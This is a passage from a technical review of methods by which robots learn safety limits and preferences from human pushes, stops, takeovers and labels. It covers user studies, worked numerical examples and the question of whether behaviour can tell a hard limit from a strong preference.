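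The robot also uses the bound to decide when to give up. If the starting box contains no acceptable weights, the corrections keep driving the estimate towards weights outside it, and the remaining space collapses onto the box's boundary. After $K-1$ corrections, the robot checks whether its estimate is within a small distance of any face of the box. If it is, the robot reports that its hypothesis space probably doesn't contain the limit. Xie and colleagues tried this on the pendulum, where the true weights were 0.6 and 1.0 and the box ended at 0.8. The method stopped after seven corrections, with the estimate moving towards the boundary.

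This test can miss failures. The proof assumes that the person has a limit and that the robot's features can express it, so the only mistake it covers is a box in the wrong place. It also doesn't cover a late push. Suppose the true limit in the mug example is 0.35 m, and the person pushes when the mug is already too close, at 0.25 m. The robot discards every limit from 0.25 m upwards, including the right one. Further outward pushes drive its estimate towards 0.25 m, well away from both ends of the range, so the test doesn't detect the error.

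### Gates, slots and a watering pot

In simulation, the method needs few corrections. Over 50 runs of the pendulum task, it took an average of 11.76 corrections to find the limit, while a competing method that also used the size of each correction took 240.38. In another simulation, a two-jointed arm learned a five-weight limit for a workspace with a narrow corridor after 25 to 30 corrections. But the simulated person was programmed to follow the method's assumptions, so these results don't show whether real people do.

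Xie and colleagues then recruited 15 students for two computer games and a task with a real arm. In one game, players taught a drone to fly through a narrow gate, and in the other they taught a robot arm to pass its gripper through a slot. They gave corrections with a keyboard, and a trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the player gave up. In the real task, a Franka arm carried a watering pot past a sink and had to pour more than 50 grams of water into the sink on the way. People corrected the arm by hand, up to 15 times per trial. When someone touched the arm, it stopped resisting, and the robot used the direction its gripper had moved as the correction.

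| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Corrections in a successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and gate | 10 | 89.3% ± 7.7% | 15.7 ± 10.6 |
| Arm and slot | 10 | 89.3% ± 11.2% | 16.5 ± 6.1 |
| Real arm pouring | 5 | 84.0% ± 16.7% | 6.88 ± 3.26 |

These are good results for so little teaching, but the theory doesn't explain them. The limits in both games had 20 weights, so each correction is only guaranteed to remove a twentieth of the hypothesis space. Even if the person would accept every set of weights in the largest ball that fits inside the starting box, the formula gives a bound of 342 corrections. Trials were capped at 25 corrections, too few to reach the bound or trigger the check for a missing limit.

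Most failures came from people's mistakes. One player started by sending the drone up when it needed to go down, and couldn't undo the mistake because the robot doesn't restore weights it has discarded. Xie and colleagues suggest loosening the cuts or filtering out suspect corrections, but leave both for future work. A follow-up, *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), makes the cuts more cautious so that false answers can't remove too much. However, it learns rewards from people's rankings of motions, so it doesn't solve the problem for limits.

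The limits the robots learned also covered less than "don't hit the gate". All the drone's targets were higher than the gate, so it always approached while climbing, and people mostly corrected it near the top edge. The learned boundary matched that edge but not the bottom one. Xie and colleagues expect that the drone would fail with a target below the gate, and recommend teaching with more varied tasks.

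The pouring study raises a different doubt, about whether people meant their pushes to set limits. The task cost rewarded the arm for reaching its destination with the pot level, and included nothing about pouring. The arm poured because the learned limit ruled out carrying the pot level past the sink. People were teaching the robot its task, but the method could represent what they taught only as a safety limit. The 84% success rate counts trials in which enough water reached the sink, so it is evidence that people could get the arm to pour, but not that they wanted to forbid it from ever carrying the pot level past the sink.

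### What a stop teaches, and what silence teaches

A person can also stop the robot. Safe MPC Alignment allows emergency stops but doesn't learn from them or from periods when the person does nothing. Other methods learn from both.

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model a supervisor who stops a robot when trouble lies ahead. The robot learns by trial and error and knows its reward, but doesn't know what is dangerous. If $c(s,a)$ is the danger of taking action $a$ in state $s$, the probability of a stop is

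$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

where $\pi$ is the robot's way of choosing actions and the sum adds up the danger it will meet if it carries on. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\delta$ describe how cautious the supervisor is. With $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=0.8$, one hazard of size 1 ten steps ahead gives a 10% chance of a stop. With $\delta=0.98$, the chance is 56%. A stop therefore implicates the states the robot was about to enter as well as the one it was in.

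The robot also records the runs that nobody stopped and treats them as evidence of safety. In a simulation with one goal and five fixed hazards, a robot given 100 rounds of feedback from a simulated supervisor earned about five times as much reward as the best robot trained without feedback.

Poletti and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of a robot that hadn't learned to avoid hazards, and to say whether and when they would stop it. In three of the four videos for which they plot the answers, the model's stopping time came close to the typical human one for at least one of several values of $\delta$. This is a lenient test because the best $\delta$ can differ between videos, but the result fits the idea that people intervene when they anticipate harm.

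The timing of corrections can also cause such a model to fail. Xie and colleagues adapted the idea as a second method to compare with their own on the pendulum. The adapted method found the limit when the simulated corrections came close to it, but failed when they came much earlier, because it inferred the limit's location from where the person acted. Although Poletti and colleagues call what they learn a constraint, their robot subtracts the estimated danger from its reward and maximises the difference, so a large enough reward would still take it through a hazard.

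In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) study a supervisor who can take over the controls, and assume that the robot is doing well enough as long as this person does nothing. The robot learns a score $Q_\theta(s,a)$ for each action, where lower is better. Actions the supervisor lets pass should score zero or less, and actions just before a takeover should score above zero. During the takeover, the supervisor's actions should score lower than the alternatives. The robot adjusts $\theta$ to break as few of these conditions as possible, then takes the lowest-scoring action at each step.

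A human driver supervised a model car, a tenth of full size, as it learned to take a sharp right turn using Expert Intervention Learning. The method treated the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of driving, as bad. A second car learned only by copying the driver's actions during takeovers. It stopped crashing sooner, after 223 samples of human driving compared with 311 for the first car, but it kept weaving because most of its training data was emergency steering. Its final jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the first car, which also learned from the times the driver did not intervene, and 0.0114 for the human driver.

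Copying takeovers can fail more badly than that. Spencer and colleagues construct a case in which a robot recovers perfectly every time but keeps driving into trouble, because it has not learned to avoid needing rescue. In theory, a robot can learn from stops alone to stay where nobody would stop it, as long as some setting of $\theta$ can separate the good actions from the bad.

All of this depends on silence meaning approval. Spencer and colleagues found that when a simulated supervisor judged similar situations differently, the robot's performance stopped improving even with more teaching, and real supervisors may be even less consistent. In the shape-sorting study by Wang, Wang and colleagues, people let some mistakes pass, and a robot that learned from silence would have counted those as good enough. Spencer and colleagues also told their driver to take over to prevent both collisions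 and jerky steering, so the car learned a single threshold for "good enough" that combined a safety limit with a preference about style.

In another approach, people label behaviour they have watched. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, consider a robot that is given its reward and a cap on total unsafe behaviour, but not which behaviour counts as unsafe. Between rounds of training, an evaluator looks at stretches of the robot's motion and marks a stretch unsafe if any part of it was. The method applies that label to every state in the stretch, then classifies a state as unsafe if it has appeared more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones.

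If the evaluator labels correctly and the robot has visited every state, the method identifies every unsafe state, because an unsafe state never appears in a stretch marked safe. However, it can misclassify a harmless state that often appears in the same stretches as unsafe ones. If lifting the mug off the shelf appears in six unsafe stretches and four safe ones, the method classifies lifting the mug as unsafe. Any behaviour that meets the learned standard therefore meets the true one, but the robot may be more cautious than necessary. Shorter stretches reduce this problem but mean more work for the evaluator.

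In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, this method reached roughly 80% of the performance of the best run by a robot that knew the true costs. A limit learned with a simple simulated robot also worked for a four-legged one in the same surroundings, with no new feedback. This is an advantage of storing the limit separately from the task. But a computer script did all the labelling, and in a comparison of ways to choose what to label, the method made about 1,950 queries, far more than anyone would want to answer by pushing a robot arm. Four of the tasks also had a cap of 35 or 40, so the robot could enter unsafe states dozens of times and still count as safe. Only the other seven, with a cap of zero, involved a hard limit.

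Other methods require less information in advance or less from the person. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) treat the cap as unknown too and learn the whole definition of safety from sparse feedback. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the person's only task is to end a run when it becomes unsafe, and the robot gets a warning system guaranteed to flag a chosen fraction of its future errors. The warning doesn't specify what the robot should do next, which may suit a signal that carries so little information.

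### Pushes about taste

Most of these methods can learn a limit because someone specifies everything else in advance. In Safe MPC Alignment, the designer writes the task cost $J$ beforehand and corrections never change it, so anything a person wants that $J$ omits can only be learned as part of the constraint $g$.

In the earlier example, where the mug passes a laptop at 25 centimetres, the person might have no limit in mind and just want more room when there is space. They would push the mug outwards in the same way, so the robot would still conclude that it must never come closer than some distance between 20 and 25 centimetres. If boxes later narrowed the gap to 15 centimetres, the robot would refuse to go through, although the person wouldn't mind if it did.

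Something similar may have happened in the pouring study. Xie and colleagues illustrate one trial in which the arm was already pouring into the sink after three corrections, but the person disliked the height and angle of the pot. After two more corrections, the arm poured as they wished. The person may have been worried about splashing or just thought it looked wrong, but in either case the robot now had a firmer limit.

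The distinction between constraints and preferences starts to blur over what counts as safe. To explain why limits differ between users, Xie and colleagues describe a restaurant robot that some diners are happy to have within a foot or two, while others feel uncomfortable and want it a little further away. That sounds like a preference, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) likewise observes that many safety constraints involve human preferences and reflect trade-offs.

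*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects more generally that methods for learning constraints need someone to separate task from safety first. Methods that infer limits from demonstrations assume that the robot knows what reward the demonstrator was pursuing. Methods that use people's judgements collect a different kind of label for each aim. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, uses one signal for which of two behaviours is more helpful and another for whether a behaviour meets a constraint. A push on a robot arm has no such label. The paper on crowd preferences instead treats feedback as an unknown mixture of several aims, which seems closer to how people correct a robot at a kitchen table.

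Xie and colleagues partly address this by allowing the person's intention to lie anywhere within a set of acceptable weights and to vary with time and context, as long as it stays inside that set. This accommodates someone whose idea of a safe distance wavers by a few centimetres. But the method still requires a group of limits that fits every correction, and every member of the group is a hard limit. Someone who wants 30 centimetres on an empty table but will accept 15 on a crowded one doesn't fit this model. Once a push on the empty table has ruled out limits below 20 centimetres, no correction on the crowded one can bring them back, because the hypothesis space only shrinks.

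## The push as a response to a passing event

A robot that learns a weight or a limit from a push keeps it after the person lets go. A lot of contact doesn't justify a lasting change. Some is accidental and gives the robot nothing to learn from, as when someone reaching for the salt catches the arm with an elbow. Other pushes are deliberate but respond to something temporary, such as a hand in the way, a cat on the table, or a box that will be unpacked by evening.

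The main argument for having a robot react to a push and then forget it is that the resulting mistakes are easier to notice and correct. If the robot forgets a wish that was meant to last, it takes its old path over the laptop the next day, and the person who cares can see the problem and push again. If it remembers a wish that no longer applies, it detours for no reason, and whoever notices may not know that a push last week caused it. Forgetting also saves the designer a lot of guesswork, because the robot needs no feature list, no model of how people push and no starting box of limits. It also keeps bad corrections from having lasting effects, such as the unneeded ones that people gave a competent arm in the shape-sorting study.

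If the robot forgets every push, people have to keep correcting it. Someone who never wants coffee over electronics would have to stand by every time the arm carries a mug past the laptop, and a hard limit that works only under supervision is of little use. The case for forgetting pushes therefore covers only some of them, and the designer still needs a way to tell which ones.

### Telling a bump from a push

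An accidental bump from an elbow is the easiest case to define. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (Lippi, Gillini and colleagues, 2021) trains neural networks to classify contact as intended or accidental while the arm works. Older systems typically compared sensor readings with hand-tuned thresholds.

The process starts with the usual estimate of contact torque from the joints, $r$. But an arm that is wiping a table is always in contact with the table. The researchers therefore recorded the task a few times with nobody touching the arm, fitted a statistical model to the forces, and had the robot subtract those as well:

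$$\hat\tau_h = r - \hat\tau_{\text{task}}$$

Whatever is left should come from a person. A first network uses the size of $\hat\tau_h$ over time to detect whether anyone is touching the arm. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from one reading to the next, so its output can depend on how a force builds up as well as how large it is.

If there is contact, a depth camera tracks the person's body and locates the touched point, which the robot needs to convert the torques into a force. A second LSTM uses the size of that force to classify the contact as intended or accidental. Neither network receives the direction of the push, whereas Xie and colleagues' method learns almost entirely from that direction.

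The robot's reaction depends on how the contact is labelled. If the contact is accidental, the arm moves away from the person. If it is intentional and on the gripper, the arm follows the person's hand, moving like a mass with a damper. If it is intentional and on another part of the arm, the joints shift while the gripper continues its task.

For the person who had supplied the training data, the first network was right on 93.7% of samples and the second on 89.3%. For four new people, they were right on 88.7% and 81.6%. The second network's 81.6% compares with about 70% for a network that always answered "intended", because about 70% of the new people's contact samples were intended. The paper doesn't specify whether the rows of its published results are the true classes or the predicted ones, so the second network was right on either 66% of accidental contact samples (if the rows are the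 true classes) or 73% (if they are the predicted ones).

Some of these errors are only delays, because Lippi and colleagues score every 20-millisecond sample separately and the networks need several samples before they can classify anything. In a demonstration where someone took hold of the gripper during table cleaning, the system recognised the contact as intended in under a second. The training data is a bigger worry. It contained about two and a half minutes of accidental contact, the researchers presumably staged most of it, and a real accident may produce a different force.

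The two reactions also end at different times. After an accident, the arm keeps moving away until a measure of the person's safety has recovered, which happens at a gap of roughly 0.4 metres with the settings used. After an intended push, it resumes its task as soon as the force stops. This is a problem when the push protected someone's hand, because the arm can return too early, as it does under plain impedance control.

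Newer work sorts contact into finer categories, but by different criteria. Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing*, treat judging intention as one of several steps, along with locating the contact and identifying what the arm has touched. They work on identifying the object, with a network that uses 200 milliseconds of joint data to distinguish a dummy human arm from a PVC tube and an aluminium profile. It was right in 82 of 90 live tests, including all 30 with the dummy arm, but the robot made the same movements as in training.

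Robot skin can pick up more detail than joint sensors. *Skin-Machine Interface with Multimodal Contact Motion Classifier* (2025) reports more than 95% accuracy in classifying 17 kinds of contact motion, using about an hour of training data. *SixthSense* (2026) estimates contact over a humanoid's whole body without skin, using the robot's own joint and motion sensing. Its demonstrations use contact both as a warning of danger and as a command, such as when someone pulls the robot's arm to make it stand up.

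### Intended doesn't mean lasting

A robot that could perfectly separate intended from accidental contact, and learned only from the intended kind, would ignore an accidental bump from an elbow. But it would still learn in full from the push that kept hot coffee away from someone's hand, because that push was intended. Lippi and colleagues' arm avoids this problem only because it learns from neither kind of contact. Classifying a push as intended lets the arm decide to yield to the hand now, but not whether to act differently in the future.

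An accidental push can also have a lasting cause. If people keep bumping into the arm at the same corner of the table, no single bump is a request, but together the bumps are a decent reason to plan a different route. Whether someone meant a push is a separate question from how long the reason for it will last, and training labels for intent contain no information about duration.

### Steering a trained policy without changing it

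Many newer robots run a policy instead of comparing paths with a weighted sum. A policy here is a trained network that takes in sensor readings and produces the next stretch of motion. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps until the result resembles the human demonstrations it was trained on. Because the starting point is random, the same policy in the same kitchen may reach for the left bowl on one run and the right bowl on the next.

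*Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from MIT and NVIDIA, lets a person influence this choice without retraining the policy. The person can click on a point in the camera image, draw a path, or move the arm by hand.

After a click, the robot searches for a motion that is likely under the policy and passes close to the clicked point. A simple method shifts the half-finished motion towards the point once per noise-removal step. The results behave roughly like samples from the sum of two distributions, so the method can produce a motion that matches the click but resembles nothing in the training data. Wang and colleagues instead repeat the shift and the noise removal several times at each noise level. This approximates the product of the two distributions, so a motion has to be both likely under the policy and close to the point. In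 a simulated maze, where some of the drawn paths ran through walls, the repeated version produced collisions in 1% of samples and the simple one in 6%. The repeated version also stayed closer to the drawings on average.

When a person pushes the arm by hand, the robot instead overwrites the first steps of its plan with the imposed movement, and the policy generates the rest from wherever the arm ends up.

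The researchers compared these inputs on a real arm in a toy kitchen. The arm had learned to put a bowl in a microwave or a sink from 60 demonstrations of each task. A person watched it begin a randomly chosen skill and tried to switch it to another.

| Input | Arm did the intended skill | Arm executed a skill successfully | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Click, with repeated sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
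| Push by hand | 89% | 37% | 30% |

*Robotic helper making mistakes?*, an MIT News article, reported a success rate 21 percent higher than that of a method without human intervention. The gain is 21 percentage points, from 34% when the policy chose at random to 55% when people steered it with clicks. Pushes communicated the person's choice best, but the arm usually failed afterward because a hand can move it into positions that the demonstrations never covered. Overall, the pushed arm did the right thing slightly less often than the arm that nobody steered. The article describes the robot as choosing, from the motions it has learned are valid, the one closest to what the person wants. This describes what happens after a click well, but a push bypasses the policy for the first few steps.

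None of these inputs changes the policy, so the intervention has no effect on the next run. That is the right outcome if the person wanted that bowl only for that evening. MIT News adds that the robot could log a correction and learn from it in later training, so that the next day it would pick the correct bowl without a nudge. Someone would then have to decide which logged nudges applied only to the evening they were given.

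Later work has made steering last a little longer. In *RoboPrompt*, by Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), a person draws a path, marks a point or gives a rough direction, and a small network turns this input into a draft motion $a$. The robot mixes the draft with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$z=(1-\gamma)\,a+\gamma\,\epsilon$$

and the policy removes the noise. (The full method uses a partly structured noise, to make the handover smoother.) At $\gamma=0$ the arm follows the draft exactly, and at $\gamma=1$ the draft has no effect. Because $\gamma$ rises with each new stretch of motion, the person's influence fades and the policy takes over again. So the input has a lifespan, but the designer chooses it in advance, and it doesn't depend on whether the cat has left the table.

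Zou and colleagues also retrain the policy on steered runs, which makes some corrections permanent. After two or three rounds of retraining one of their policies, the average number of interventions across three tasks fell from 2.86 to 1.60. A filter keeps only successful runs that resemble expert demonstrations and don't take much longer. This removes clumsy examples, but a smooth detour around a cat could pass the filter.

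According to *VG-Steer* (2026), steering changes which motions a policy samples but can't supply a missing skill, so it helps competent policies most. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) similarly argues that staying within a policy's existing range of actions restricts which preferences a robot can accommodate. If the mug passed straight over the laptop in every demonstration, clicking on the far side of the table may not make the robot go around it. Zou and colleagues draft the motion with a separate network partly to get past this limit.

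### When no known preference explains the push

Situational confidence, the remedy for missing features, is a compromise between learning fully from every push and learning from none. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a person who pushes an arm because it is too close to her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it has one for height above the table. Because the push also happens to lower the arm, the ordinary weight update teaches the robot to travel lower. But someone who wanted a lower path would push straight down, so Bobu and colleagues reason that the person must have meant something else, "or possibly nothing at all".

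Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, develop this into a general method. They return to the noisily rational model and give it an explicit reliability parameter, $\beta$:

$$P(u_h\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta\,C_\theta(u_h)}}{\int e^{-\beta\,C_\theta(\tilde u)}\,d\tilde u}$$

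$C_\theta(u_h)$ is the cost of a push $u_h$ for someone with weights $\theta$. It combines the features of the resulting path with the effort of pushing, and lower is better. At $\beta=0$ every push is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the model expects people to choose the best push almost every time. Designers usually fix $\beta$. Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the weights, by keeping a joint belief $b(\theta,\beta)$, which is a probability for every combination of the two, and updating it after each push:

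$$b'(\theta,\beta)\propto P(u_h\mid\theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)$$

An invented example shows what happens to $\beta$. Suppose the robot considers only two preferences, a lower path or more room around the laptop. A person can push the arm down, sideways away from the laptop, or back towards its base. Under either preference, the matching push has a cost of 0 and the other two each have a cost of 2. The reliability $\beta$ is either 2 or 0, and the four combinations of preference and $\beta$ start out equally probable. The table gives the probability of two of the pushes under each combination.

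| Preference and reliability | Push down | Push back |
|---|---|---|
| Lower path, $\beta=2$ | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| More room around laptop, $\beta=2$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Either preference, $\beta=0$ | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the person pushes down, the probability that they want a lower path rises from 50% to 79%. If they push the arm back, both preferences predict the push equally badly at $\beta=2$, so the probability of $\beta=0$ rises from 50% to 95%. The robot infers that neither preference explains the push and leaves each at 50%.

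Situational confidence is low when $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$ the robot can consider. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone might then stop and ask for clarification, while one that gets only occasional corrections might discard the push and carry on. Discarding the push means the robot learns nothing from it. The arm still gives way under the hand, because the impedance controller works regardless of what the robot infers.

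### A shortcut for a moving arm

Computing the full joint belief takes too long while someone is holding the arm, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues split the problem in two. The robot first works out which features the corrected path has. Then it finds $u_h^*$, the smallest push that would have produced the same features, and compares the two:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u_h\rVert^2-\lVert u_h^*\rVert^2)}$$

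Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Suppose an arm has seven joints, $\lambda=1$ and the push has size 5. If the smallest sufficient push had size 4.9, the person wasted almost no effort and $\hat\beta$ is about 3.5. If a push of size 1 would have been enough, $\hat\beta$ is about 0.15. The second case arises when someone shoves the arm sideways and height is the only feature in the robot's model. The shove lowers the arm slightly, but a gentle downward push would have done the same.

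The robot still needs to know which values of $\hat\beta$ count as low. The researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and fitted one distribution of $\hat\beta$ to the pushes that the robot's features could explain and another to those they couldn't. From these the robot computes the probability that a new push is explainable, and uses it to scale the weight update:

$$\hat\theta'=\hat\theta-\alpha\,\frac{\Gamma_1}{\Gamma_1+\Gamma_0}\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

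$\Gamma_1$ measures how well the observations fit the hypothesis that the push is explainable, and $\Gamma_0$ measures how well they fit the hypothesis that it is not. The update has a minus sign because the weights now multiply costs. When the fraction is 1, the update is the same as Bajcsy and colleagues', and when it is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

In the earlier worked example, one push changed the weights on path length and the laptop from $(-1, 0)$ to $(-0.4, -1.0)$, and the arm then went all the way round the laptop. If the fraction had been 0.1, the new weights would have been $(-0.94, -0.1)$. The straight path would still have scored best, at $-0.59$ against $-0.69$ for the path as pushed, so the arm would have gone back to crossing the laptop. A designer would want this on the next run if the push was about a passing hand, but if it was about the laptop, the robot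 would have failed to learn to avoid it.

### The experiments

Bobu and colleagues ran their experiments on a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. In one experiment, 12 people gave complete demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the arm away from the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right weights for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the model had no feature, the robot had low confidence in every set of weights.

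Two other cases went less well. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was the reason. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's feature rewarded lowering it to table height at once, so sensible demonstrations looked noisy. The robot was often unsure after a single demonstration, but all 12 together led it to the right answer.

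For corrections, 12 more people pushed the arm once per run to change its height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The robot didn't learn during these runs. Afterwards, the researchers computed $\hat\beta$ as if the robot had known only some of the features. The value was significantly higher for pushes meant to change a known feature ($F(1,521)=9.91$, $p=0.0017$). Pushes meant to change an unknown feature also changed the known ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false.

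Another 12 people then taught the arm while it was learning, without knowing how the two versions of the update worked. The arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and the robot either had a feature for that mistake or lacked it. Regret here measured how far the features of the robot's path ended up from those of the right path. When the robot lacked the feature, the confidence-based update had significantly lower regret than the ordinary one ($p=0.001$), and its weights changed less during learning ($p=0.0025$). When the robot had the feature, regret didn't differ significantly between the two ($p=0.9991$). People reported less unintended learning with the confidence-based update ($F(1,7)=9.15$, $p=0.0046$), but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted didn't differ significantly between versions.

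This is good evidence that the method prevents one kind of harm. As Bobu and colleagues say, it doesn't help the robot find out what the person wanted. The 2018 study was also small and used a few hand-written features. The shortcut for $\hat\beta$ requires knowing which features a smaller push would need to reproduce, so it doesn't carry over directly to later methods such as Mehta and Losey's, which dropped the feature list.

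### A good fit can still be a passing event

Bobu and colleagues regard false confidence as perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. A person may want something outside the robot's hypothesis space, yet their push may fit something inside it, as happened with the laptop. This is more likely in a larger hypothesis space, which gives the robot more preferences that could fit the push. They suggest collecting more, and more varied, input, because a wrong explanation that fits one push is unlikely to fit many. But a person shielding a hand may push only once, so the robot may not get that extra input.

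Low confidence is also ambiguous, because the method can't tell whether the robot's hypothesis space has a gap or its model of people is wrong. Suppose someone wants the robot to avoid the laptop, but reaches across the table and shoves the arm at an awkward angle. $\hat\beta$ may be low even though the robot has the right feature, and a skilful push about something it has no feature for can produce the same value.

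A further problem for momentary corrections is that $\beta$ measures how well a preference fits a push, not how long the preference will hold. None of the experiments involved a passing event. The researchers were testing for missing features, and in the user study they kept the objects and the person in the same places throughout.

Suppose the robot has a feature for distance from the laptop, and someone pushes the mug directly away from the laptop because a child is reaching for the keyboard. The push is an efficient way to increase that distance, so confidence is high and the robot applies nearly the full update, even though the reason for the push is temporary. Now suppose someone pushes the arm away from their face because they always want it kept away, and the robot has no feature for faces. Confidence is low, so the robot learns almost nothing from a correction that was meant to last.

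Bobu and colleagues say they would like to extend the method to people who change their minds about what matters. That would help with some temporary wishes, but the person who protected the child hasn't changed their mind and would push the arm away again if the child came back.

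## Whether behaviour can separate a limit from a strong preference

Suppose a robot has established that a person pushed it deliberately and for a lasting reason, which is to keep coffee away from the laptop. The robot still has to work out whether carrying coffee over the laptop is forbidden or just unwelcome. Watching the person may never settle this, because in any one setting a limit and a large enough penalty produce the same behaviour. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether even unlimited observations of the kind available could single out one explanation.

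### Two routes to the table

In the laptop and boxes example, now with new invented numbers, the direct route is 1.0 m long, with 0.3 m of it over the laptop, and the detour is 1.3 m long. One robot minimises path length plus a penalty of 2 per metre over the laptop. For this robot the direct route totals $1.0+2\times 0.3=1.6$, so it takes the detour. A second robot, which may never cross the laptop, also takes the detour, so repeating this trip would never tell the two apart. Their choices differ only when the detour is longer than 1.6 m. If boxes stretch it to 2.0 m, for instance, the first robot crosses the laptop and the second still goes round.

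The same arithmetic applies when the robot is inferring a person's penalty. If someone insists on a detour of length $L$, any penalty they have in mind must be above $(L-1.0)/0.3$ per metre. Insisting on the 1.3 m detour shows only that the penalty is above 1. Insisting on a 2.0 m detour raises this to 3.3, and a 4.0 m detour raises it to 10. No detour can prove that the person has a limit, because a large enough finite penalty would explain the same choice. But if the person knowingly lets the mug cross the laptop, they don't have an absolute rule against it.

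The difference between a limit and a strong preference may matter later even if nobody can observe it now. If no detour in the kitchen is longer than 4 m, a penalty of 11 and a limit lead to the same trips. The trips may differ when boxes block every detour and the robot has to choose between crossing the laptop and leaving the coffee on the shelf, or when the family moves house.

Human inconsistency helps a little in telling a limit from a strong preference. Under the noisily rational model with a reliability of 10, a person with a penalty of 2 would take the direct route on about one trip in 21, and a person with a limit never would. A long record with no direct trips is therefore evidence against a penalty of 2. With a penalty of 4, though, the person would take the direct route on only about one trip in 8,000, so distinguishing that penalty from a limit depends entirely on whether the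 model describes rare lapses correctly.

The same ambiguity arises in inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers the limits an expert obeys from demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two paths. The shortest path earns a reward of 10 and passes through a state $s^c$. The second shortest earns 9 and avoids $s^c$, and the expert always takes the second. A learner can explain this by banning $s^c$ or by attaching a penalty of $1+\eta$ to it, where $\eta$ is any positive number. If the second path's reward falls to $9-2\eta$, a learner that inferred the ban still avoids $s^c$, but one that inferred the penalty values the shortest path at $10-(1+\eta)=9-\eta$ and takes it.

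The laptop example has the same structure. The total penalty for crossing is 0.6 and the detour is 0.3 m longer than the direct route, so $\eta$ is 0.3. The change that Liu and colleagues describe corresponds to a detour of 1.9 m. They present the choice between a ban and a penalty as a choice of inductive bias, which is how a learner extends what it has seen to new cases. Both options fit the demonstrations, so the designer has to choose between them.

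### What a binding limit hides

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the observer knows the limits and ask what the behaviour then reveals about the reward. Their smallest case has one state and two actions, with true rewards of 0 and 2. Without a limit, the noisily rational agent would choose the second action 88% of the time. A safety rule caps that action at 75%, so the agent chooses it exactly 75% of the time.

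An observer who doesn't know about the cap would look for rewards that make a noisy agent choose the second action three times as often as the first. The only reward difference that fits is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, but the true difference is 2. An observer who knows about the cap would find that every difference from 1.10 upwards fits, including the true one, because making the second action more attractive can't push the agent past the cap.

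Their general result says that the observed behaviour $\mu$ is optimal for exactly the rewards of the form

$$r=\nabla f(\mu)+u+\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\xi_i\Psi_i,\qquad \xi_i\ge 0$$

This version applies to agents with the usual kind of noise. The term $\nabla f(\mu)$ is what an observer would infer without limits, and $u$ is any change that never affects behaviour, such as adding the same amount to every reward. $\Psi_i$ is the quantity that limit $i$ caps, and a limit is active when the behaviour is at that limit. Only active limits add directions in which the reward could be larger, one for each limit. If the true difference in the example were 0.5, the agent would choose the second action only 62% of the time, so the cap would be inactive and the observer could recover the difference exactly.

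In the same example, a penalty can precisely reproduce the effect of a limit. With no cap but 0.90 subtracted from the second action's reward, the agent again chooses that action 75% of the time. The penalty stops matching the limit if someone lifts the cap, because the real agent then chooses the action 88% of the time, while an observer who had learned the penalty would still predict 75%.

A limit therefore hides the person's other preferences. If their rule always forces a detour, their trips past the laptop look the same whether they care a lot about short trips or hardly at all. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the reward can be recovered if the features it may depend on are sufficiently independent of the quantities the limits cap. That condition fails here because the possible preference and the possible limit both concern the distance travelled over the laptop.

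### Inferring limits by holding the reward fixed

Most research on inferring limits avoids the ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the approach that much later work builds on. They start from the noisily rational model, with a reward $R(\xi)$ for each path $\xi$. A set of limits $C$ removes some paths, and the remaining ones share out the probability:

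$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if } C \text{ permits } \xi,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

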